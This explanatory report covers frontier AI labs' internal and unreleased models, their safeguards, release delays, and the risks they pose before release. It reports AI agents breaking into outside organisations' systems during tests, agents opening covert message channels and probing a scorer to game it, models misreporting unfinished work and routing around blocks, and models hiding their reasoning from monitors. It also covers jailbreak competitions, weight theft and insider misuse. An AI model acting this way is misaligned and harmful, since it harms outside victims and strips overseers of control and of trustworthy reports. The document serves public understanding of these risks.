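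A lot therefore depends on whether Fable's safeguards hold. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to defeat a similar set of safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks for individual tasks but no universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all cyber tasks. In a private competition on Fable itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded, but participants had no API access, so they could not heavily automate their attacks. The UK institute's experts got answers to single harmful cyber questions within hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it through a whole one. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them when someone breaks through.

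Fable's extra classifiers are separate from its weights, so anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the classifiers, even if the developer had only sold the filtered version. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered biological capabilities, though it doesn't believe such states are currently prioritizing this.

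Anthropic can also lift safeguards for individual fields. It planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cyber classifiers still on. In September, Anthropic kept the split between a general and a restricted version with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026).

### Levels of cyber access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Astra with different levels of cyber access, but doesn't give the levels separate names. Astra has a "Critical" cybersecurity rating, which means it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer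 when the browser opened a web page.

OpenAI made the publicly released version refuse advanced cyber tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a flaw. Defenders also write these programs to check that a flaw is real and that a repair works, so the refusals hinder their work.

At launch, OpenAI gave fuller access to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, one of two levels in its programme for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* explains that Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red is for more advanced tasks, such as vulnerability research and checking whether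 exploits work. It includes a specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Tarre's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (2026). Red users can therefore get a different model as well as looser safeguards.

These levels are another reason a published score may not describe the public product. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and when tested on a newer set of 20 flaws, it also found and exploited two previously unknown ones. OpenAI says the results it shows for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default settings.

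Some approved users are large organizations. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, and that the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland have access to OpenAI's cyber models. The EU agency used them to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, all of which now have fixes.

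### What agents can do inside the company

The public and restricted versions of these models differ mainly in which requests they refuse. A model used inside the company may also have far broader permissions. Kwon and Casper list several that developers can grant: reading private code, changing experimental code, starting training runs and connecting to other internal AI systems. A public chatbot cannot run code on its developer's servers or change the production systems that serve customers.

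Employees can have more control than customers over how a model is set up. Some can rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any conversation) or change which tools it uses. An employee could turn the model towards a harmful goal on purpose, or by accident with badly written instructions.

The contrast is weaker when the outside product is an agent rather than a chatbot. Stripe, a payments company, used Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of its code in a day. Stripe estimated that the work would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The agent also had deep access to private code, where a mistake could affect many people. The developer's case is still different because its code and servers produce the next model, so an agent's error there could affect systems that haven't been released yet.

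In one of Anthropic's examples of internal work, Claude wrote the tools for a researcher's experiment on altering a model's internal activity, ran the experiment and reported the results. In another session, it evaluated four model snapshots. It also translated a set of safety-test prompts into six languages, but in doing so overwrote a change that another Claude session had made to the same code.

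Anthropic searched 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Claude for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 of them, Claude stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In nine (about 1%), it worked around a block instead of stopping. The figures are approximate because Anthropic used Claude to identify the problems.

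Claude made one of these mistakes while monitoring a newly released change to Anthropic's production systems. It reported the release was healthy after checking for only one kind of error, and later underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20. A chatbot that made a similar mistake would have misinformed its user, but here people were relying on the answer to run a live service. In another case, Anthropic's rules required two approvals for code written by an agent, and Claude tried to get a change through with one, but a permission check blocked it. Limiting what an agent can do is therefore also a safeguard, and it works even when the model's training and judgement fail.

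Kwon and Casper describe internal systems as having reduced safeguards. That description fits protections against misuse better than protections against the model's own actions. Anthropic says it can monitor Claude much more closely inside the company than at other organisations. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company requires Astra-class models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them. It also isolates them more strictly, encrypts saved copies of the weights and monitors everything the models do, including their written reasoning. OpenAI modelled the monitoring it added for customers on its internal system.

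In April 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies used their internal models with little scrutiny, but had no public evidence either way. The companies' 2026 documents provide some evidence of scrutiny, though it is self-reported.

OpenAI tightened its internal controls after its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a cyber evaluation in July. Its later tests suggest that the safeguards then protecting its public products would have prevented this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the incident, together with early signs of Astra's abilities, made work on monitoring and containment during training more urgent. In simulated cyber tests based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards tried to get into off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

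Astra also did better in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks when testers told it to. OpenAI has mostly seen this behaviour when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, but it now wants ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on its written reasoning.

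## How far unreleased models are ahead, and why companies hold them back

Customers can now use GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, so outsiders can compare them with other models. It is harder to find out how far ahead of them a company's newest internal model is. That lead can be measured by how long the company has had the model or by how much more the model can do. Dates are easier to find, although companies rarely publish when their staff began using a model.

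### How long companies have waited

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. It used the time to test the model and train it to refuse harmful requests.

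A company's latest product may not be its best model, even on launch day. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*. OpenAI launched GPT-5 a few weeks later, but AI Frontiers reported that the company would not release the olympiad model for months.

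The known waits in 2026 were mostly shorter. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with new cyberattack abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. That figure covers only the time until the announcement, not until public access. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said the results came from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September.

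OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. It had planned to do so in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead seven weeks later, so the cancellation delayed the next Astra release by only a matter of weeks.

### What a few months are worth

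Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. If a company's internal models improve at the same rate, its lead in points is the yearly rate multiplied by the fraction of a year it holds a model back. At 15 points a year, a six-week wait gives

15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points,

and a six-month wait gives 7.5. At 14 points a year the figures are 1.6 and 7. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and GPT-6 Astra 167. Six weeks is therefore worth about a tenth of the distance between those two models, and six months a bit over two-fifths.

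These figures are averages, and they can be badly wrong about a particular model because capability rises in steps. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 26 weeks, each 7 points better than the last, and releases it after six weeks. The internal model is 7 points ahead for those six weeks. For the other 20 weeks, the company's best model is public and the lead is zero. The average lead is 7 × 6/26, or 1.6 points, which matches the calculation above but is not the actual lead on any day. Waiting longer to release a model makes the lead last longer, but the size of the lead depends on how much better the new model is.

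A single score also averages over skills, so a lead of a few points in general ability can hide a much larger lead in one skill. Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for example, was about ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to write a working Firefox exploit. The index also covers only models that someone has been able to test, so if progress inside the companies has sped up recently, the yearly rate doesn't yet reflect it.

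### Mathematics from models nobody else can use

Mathematics offers the best public evidence about unreleased models, because people who can't use the model can still check its proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families. A family can contain a main result along with its consequences or alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so 372 out of 4,000 is not the model's success rate.

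The ability seems to have arrived quickly. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI said in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. That would fit a large jump in ability better than steady growth, although OpenAI did not say at the time which problems it meant.

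Mathematicians have verified only part of the October collection. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that none of the three had a Lean proof. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings. Some papers are hard to check because they are badly written. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) quotes a senior mathematician who said he would have put one "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

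One of the October claims concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, whose input can be any complex number except 1, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. The location of these zeros determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given value. The claim from OpenAI's model was weaker, that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Earlier results had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows farther up the complex plane.

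On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He did not say in his note which version of Claude he used, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as internal. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper.

Mathematicians have verified at least the formal version of this proof. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which checks that every step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. But a proof can pass every check and still prove the wrong thing if somebody translated the problem into Lean incorrectly. The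 Lean and Mathlib communities therefore put the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean. On 21 November the communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints.

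Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a record of his own checks, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). All 175,187 Lean modules compiled, and the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a more general hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all L-functions. Because it shows that every zero other than the negative even integers has real part 1/2, it also proves OpenAI's October claim that no zero has real part greater than 7/8, whether or not OpenAI's own argument was sound.

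Human acceptance will take longer. In early December no journal had published a readable account, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, which requires publication, at least two years of waiting and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof, IBTimes Australia reports. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight and that this one does not. That may be a good objection to calling it a mathematical triumph, but it matters less for judging what the model can do, because finding a correct argument of that length is difficult even if readers learn nothing from it.

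It is less clear how much of this was due to the unreleased model. Alpöge, an expert, worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, and steered the work towards a promising approach before Claude overtook him. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, Anthropic said in August that an unreleased Claude had improved a result related to the hypothesis, but stressed that it had not proved the hypothesis itself. Better models, a better approach or more attempts could each explain the progress between August and November.

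Results also depend on how much a company spends running a model. OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million and ran 10,000 AI systems to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Few customers could afford to repeat that, even with the same model. (Alpöge and a colleague, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which the company denies.) By contrast, the tokens needed to find the ten results of August would have cost roughly $2,000 at the price of OpenAI's Sol model.

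Public models can do original mathematics too. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta said that its Muse Spark model, used through an ordinary chat window, had helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems. Measuring the gap properly would require giving a released model the same 4,000 problems and the same computing time.

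The proof surprised forecasters. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Clay prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters who see only public models may well underestimate what companies can do, but they could also have misjudged how fast AI in general was improving. Williams adds that a talent for mathematics may not carry over to much beyond code.

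### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026) makes the broadest claim about the gap in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates told her that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They did not claim any model had overtaken people in virtually every field.

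According to the sources, reinforcement learning causes part of the problem. As models improve, they get better at earning high scores in ways the developer didn't intend, for instance by bypassing a safety restriction. Monitoring is getting harder too. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch rule-breaking, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than their developers to be able to trick them.

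Some staff think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. People inside both companies have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. In one version, outsiders would get products for business, science or mathematics that draw on a model without exposing its full abilities. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use would still carry risks. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

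An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model is not safe just because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might delay its work or withhold models despite the expense. The spokesperson cited a recent model whose pretraining Anthropic had delayed to improve security. Neither statement confirms or denies that the internal models are far more powerful. The companies' leaders have voiced similar worries in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised "Perplexity and Intelligence", an essay in which the company's chief scientist proposes industry-wide limits on AI development.

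The article has two dozen sources, so it is unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the story. But all of the sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. The article gives the mathematical results and the Hugging Face attack as examples, but it gives no benchmark score for any unreleased model, so readers can't tell whether "far more powerful" means 5 points on Epoch's index or 20.

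The claims about monitoring have better support, because OpenAI itself has found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear from the employees directly. Testimony from named employees, along with test results, would be much stronger evidence than the article could offer.

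### Why a company might hold a model back

The most ordinary reason companies hold a model back is that they haven't finished testing it. If testers find problems, the company may train the model further and test it again. AI Frontiers attributes the months that models spend inside their companies partly to this work. The best-documented early case is GPT-4, which spent seven months in-house before its release.

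Tests can also reveal a problem that the developer can't fix in time. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case, because OpenAI abandoned a planned release. The concern was that the model might act without permission, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Better filters might have helped with GPT-2, but they would do less to stop an agent that ignores the limits of its task.

The cost of serving a model is a weaker explanation for keeping it entirely private, because a company can charge more for an expensive model or limit its use, as OpenAI does with Astra. Cost may still delay the release of an experimental system. According to The Decoder, the olympiad model reasoned for hours and used a lot of computation to write its answers, and a company might want to make such a model cheaper to run before selling it.

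Companies also have reason to hold back a model if competitors could buy it and use it to speed up their own research, a concern raised by AI Frontiers. Anthropic clearly worries about this, since it blocks Fable 5 from helping with frontier model development and tries to detect distillation. But it still sold the model with these restrictions instead of keeping it secret.

Withholding a model might make it harder to copy, because other developers can't distil a model they can't query. Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, or roughly 5 points at the index's recent rate. If that lag is measured from a closed model's release, two months of internal use before release would put open-weight models about six months behind the company's internal model. This assumes that open-weight developers depend on copying, but competitors can also make the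 same advances independently. OpenAI and Anthropic announced solutions to two of the Clay Institute's problems within about two months of each other, each using a model the other could not inspect.

The last reason is that a strong model may be worth more to a company for its own research than as a product. AI Frontiers expects this incentive to grow as models get closer to human ability at technical work. By August 2025, Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI. But a company can both use a model and sell it, as Anthropic does with some of its models. Keeping a model exclusive makes commercial sense only if the head start is worth more than the lost sales, or if the company has too few chips to both serve customers and run its own research. Google uses its coding assistant, Gemini for Google, only internally, but that doesn't prove this incentive is why, because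 Google trained it on proprietary data, which would be reason enough not to sell it.

Public evidence is strongest for testing and safety failures as reasons to hold a model back, though companies have more to gain from announcing a safety delay than from admitting a commercial one. Outsiders often can't tell which reason applies. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release its mathematical model responsibly, according to Free Press Journal, but it didn't name the model or give a date. People who later tried GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't know whether they were using a version of it.

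## How a model can cause harm before it is released

A company that withholds a model from the public usually keeps testing and using it, and stores the weights on its servers. People outside the company can be harmed even though they cannot use the model themselves.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, points out that a company can endanger outsiders just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. A thief may copy the model, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody gave it. The essay compares AI models with consumer products. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run clinical trials of medical devices before selling them, which works because these products mainly endanger the people who buy them. The same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers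 or mass adoption.

METR compared frontier models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone has a product. It still thought testing before release was necessary. It also wanted companies to look for dangerous capabilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and to disclose how they handle models the public cannot see.

In early 2025 these routes to harm were mostly predictions. There are now several documented cases of models breaking into other organisations' systems during their developers' tests and training, but there is still little evidence on theft and insider misuse. A fourth route, AI that speeds up AI research, could make the other three more dangerous.

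### Models that act without permission

An agent can do damage that no user asked for. A company gives it a difficult task, some tools and, during training, a reward for success. If the agent gets stuck, it may look for a way to finish that goes outside the limits of the task. If the barriers around it have a gap and nobody notices in time, it can get into someone else's computer system.

Several incidents in 2026 followed roughly this course. The last column shows the time from the day each incident began, as a range where only the month is public.

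| Incident | When | Model | Who was harmed | Who discovered it | Days until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in a January test | January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An outside organisation | Anthropic, in August | 221–251 |
| Claude in later tests | From April | Opus 4.7 (public), Mythos 5 (restricted release) and a research model (unreleased) | Three organisations | Anthropic, in July | 91–120 for the earliest |
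| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | Internal agent without public safeguards | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | OpenAI, by 12 August | 83 to the agency, 97 to the public |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Mainly an unreleased research model, joined by GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | 5 by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Indian organisations | Not public | OpenAI and Anthropic models, not named | Several, mostly in IT and financial services | The developers | Not public |

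The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training runs in May and June for research models that the company did not intend to release. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, and later a way to reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity brought the server down. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The cybersecurity tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

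The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with very large reasoning budgets rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier things. From 11 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and they obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

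*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, carried out at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. OpenAI (2026) had initially said, on 21 July, that its models were looking for the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it accept their answers as honestly obtained. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

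OpenAI had asked the agent in the Medicare case to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI waited another four weeks to email Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff did not read the email until the next day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

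OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* urged other developers to do the same search. The company and its testing partner, Irregular, had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, while looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, took credentials from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It also reports that Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to go further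 into its systems. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says Its AI Models Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*, two of the three organisations did not know about the incidents until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. Staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

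The Indian cases came to light in October, when developers voluntarily reported them to CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that the developers' agents had read business records, including personal data and confidential material, "during research and evaluation activity". None of the affected organisations had detected the access. The agency did not name the developers, but a senior official identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*.

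### How much the incidents prove about unreleased models

Public models took part in some of these incidents, so being unreleased can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated part of the attack on Hugging Face and copied some of the company's private test data into a public dataset. According to OpenAI, the unreleased model that led the attack was comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI ran both models without the guardrails on its public products. Those guardrails would have recognised the activity as unsafe, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI also gave some agents far more reasoning time than any customer can buy.

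These conditions are typical inside AI developers, though. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies, counts a public model as internally deployed when the company runs it with weaker filters, extra capabilities or wider access. By that definition, every incident in the table for which the conditions are public involved an internal model. Whether a model counts as unreleased also depends on the date. The early version of Opus 4.6 got into someone else's systems when Anthropic was testing it in January, before the company launched the finished model in February.

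Of the three models Anthropic reported on in July, the unreleased research model behaved best. According to CyberScoop, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but dismissed them, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026, which it took as evidence of a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that the target was real. That is encouraging, but the models faced different scenarios, so the comparison is weak. Anthropic later put Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 through a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. They took those actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one.

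Fixing the configuration mistake would not remove the problem either. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, the model also took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The best reason for doubt is that the harm so far has been small and rare. Ministers called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found its agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names but no patient records. The Indian official also described the damage as relatively limited. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. It later searched some 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found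 no others as serious as the four it already knew about.

But a rare event becomes likely when a company runs enough agents. At one incident per 47,000 runs, a million runs of the same kind would produce about 21. The rate for ordinary internal work is probably much lower, because most of it doesn't involve asking a model to break into things, but the Medicare case shows that it isn't zero. It is also hard to say how many incidents remain unknown, because most of the victims didn't notice. A researcher at Palisade Research told Reuters he suspected that other major developers had had similar incidents.

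Anthropic defended its testing by saying that a developer tests a model before release because it doesn't yet know what the model can do, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That is a good reason to test, and also to be careful about where the tests are run. Most of the incidents happened during tests that are supposed to make release safe. If companies test earlier, as METR recommends, they will also run dangerous tests earlier and will need secure places to run them.

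### Theft of the weights

A thief needs only a model's weights to run it. The developer keeps copies on the servers that train and run the model, and some employees, contractors and programs need access to them. A thief who compromises any of these can copy the weights and use the model outside the developer's control. The developer can fix the security flaw afterwards but can't get the copy back. METR considers this a reason to improve security before training a more powerful model, because the risk of theft begins as soon as the weights exist and lasts as long as the company keeps them.

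The most capable potential thieves are states. AI Frontiers noted in August 2025 that the cost of training a leading model was approaching $1 billion, and that training required chips that American export controls try to keep from rival countries. Copying a finished model would avoid much of that expense. A government that wanted to overtake American companies would have to steal a model before its release, because a government that waited for the public version would still be months behind. Criminals might want a model for cyberattacks, and a rival company might want one for research.

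Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than running a public chatbot. The hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters needed 160,000 chips because it had more than a billion users. The model fills 2 terabytes, so a thief who is the only user could hold a copy on 20 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. Copying the model over a connection of one gigabit per second would take only about four and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes more than 18 days, which gives its security team a better chance of noticing. Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

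In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for frontier developers, which are still the usual standard. Level 1 is enough to keep out hobby hackers. A level 3 system can probably withstand criminal gangs and insiders, and a level 4 system can probably withstand most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies. A level 5 system could plausibly withstand most of those agencies' top-priority operations, with protections comparable to those around nuclear weapons. Google described its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 as aligned with level 2.

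*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier developers were at roughly level 3 by 2026. Anthropic had also introduced some measures associated with level 4, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Level 3 does not cover attacks by the states that would have the most to gain from them, and Anthropic believes that a determined and sophisticated state might succeed. OpenAI has tightened access to its weights since the July attack, but the public can't easily tell how close that brings the company to level 4.

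Most past lapses have been simpler than a state operation. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned details of its technology. In July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor. In the last two cases, people could have used models not meant for them, but none of the three incidents involved stolen weights.

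The lack of a known theft is the main reason to doubt that the danger is as great as these sources suggest, though an undetected theft would look the same from outside. The thief's advantage would also be temporary, lasting roughly six months if open-weight models trail the internal model by about that much. How much harm a thief could do in that time depends on the capability. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026, so an attacker could do a lot with a cyber model in half a year. For biological weapons, the time may matter less than the missing safeguards.

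The essay's main proposal is to give internal models stronger protection than the company's best public model when they pose a greater risk. To do this, a company needs a list of its internal models, including helpful-only versions, which are models without refusals, models built for internal research, and "model organisms", which researchers train to cheat or deceive so that they can study the behaviour. Some of these may never go through a full safety evaluation because nobody plans to release them. OpenAI's safety framework already requires extra safeguards for any model that reaches a Critical level of capability, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". A less capable helpful-only model could fall below that level and still be more dangerous to lose than the public flagship.

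Better security costs money and slows research down. AI Frontiers expects companies to spend too little on it for that reason, and because a slower company may lose to a less careful one. Developers now have to guard against outsiders and also consider that one of their own models might try to copy or tamper with the weights, because in July OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

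### Misuse by people inside the company

Public chatbots have safeguards because any user might misuse them, but a company trusts its own employees and may give them a helpful-only model, permission to change its instructions and no usage limit. An employee with this access who wanted to break into a competitor's systems or manipulate an election would not need to jailbreak the model. The model would do much of the skilled work, so the employee would need fewer accomplices. Detecting the misuse would depend on the company's own monitoring, and the people who run it might be the ones responsible.

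METR's essay says employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. It also explains why secrecy makes the risk worse. If people know that an unrestricted image generator can produce a convincing photograph of any scene, they can be suspicious of photographs, but they are easier to fool when only the developer knows. An unreleased model that is exceptionally good at persuasion or finding software flaws poses the same problem, because nobody outside the company will have prepared for it.

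A more ambitious version of the argument concerns whole companies and their leaders. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, describes a scenario in which a company uses its best model to do the work of AI researchers, its scarcest and most valuable labour. The company pulls ahead of its competitors and has less reason to sell the model. If the process continues, a few people end up with abilities that no government or rival can match or even see. The group believes this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly.

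"AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and co-authors, explains how such an advantage could become political power. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could replace those people would remove that check. The leaders of an AI company or a government might make the systems loyal to them above all else, possibly in secret, or keep the strongest capabilities for themselves.

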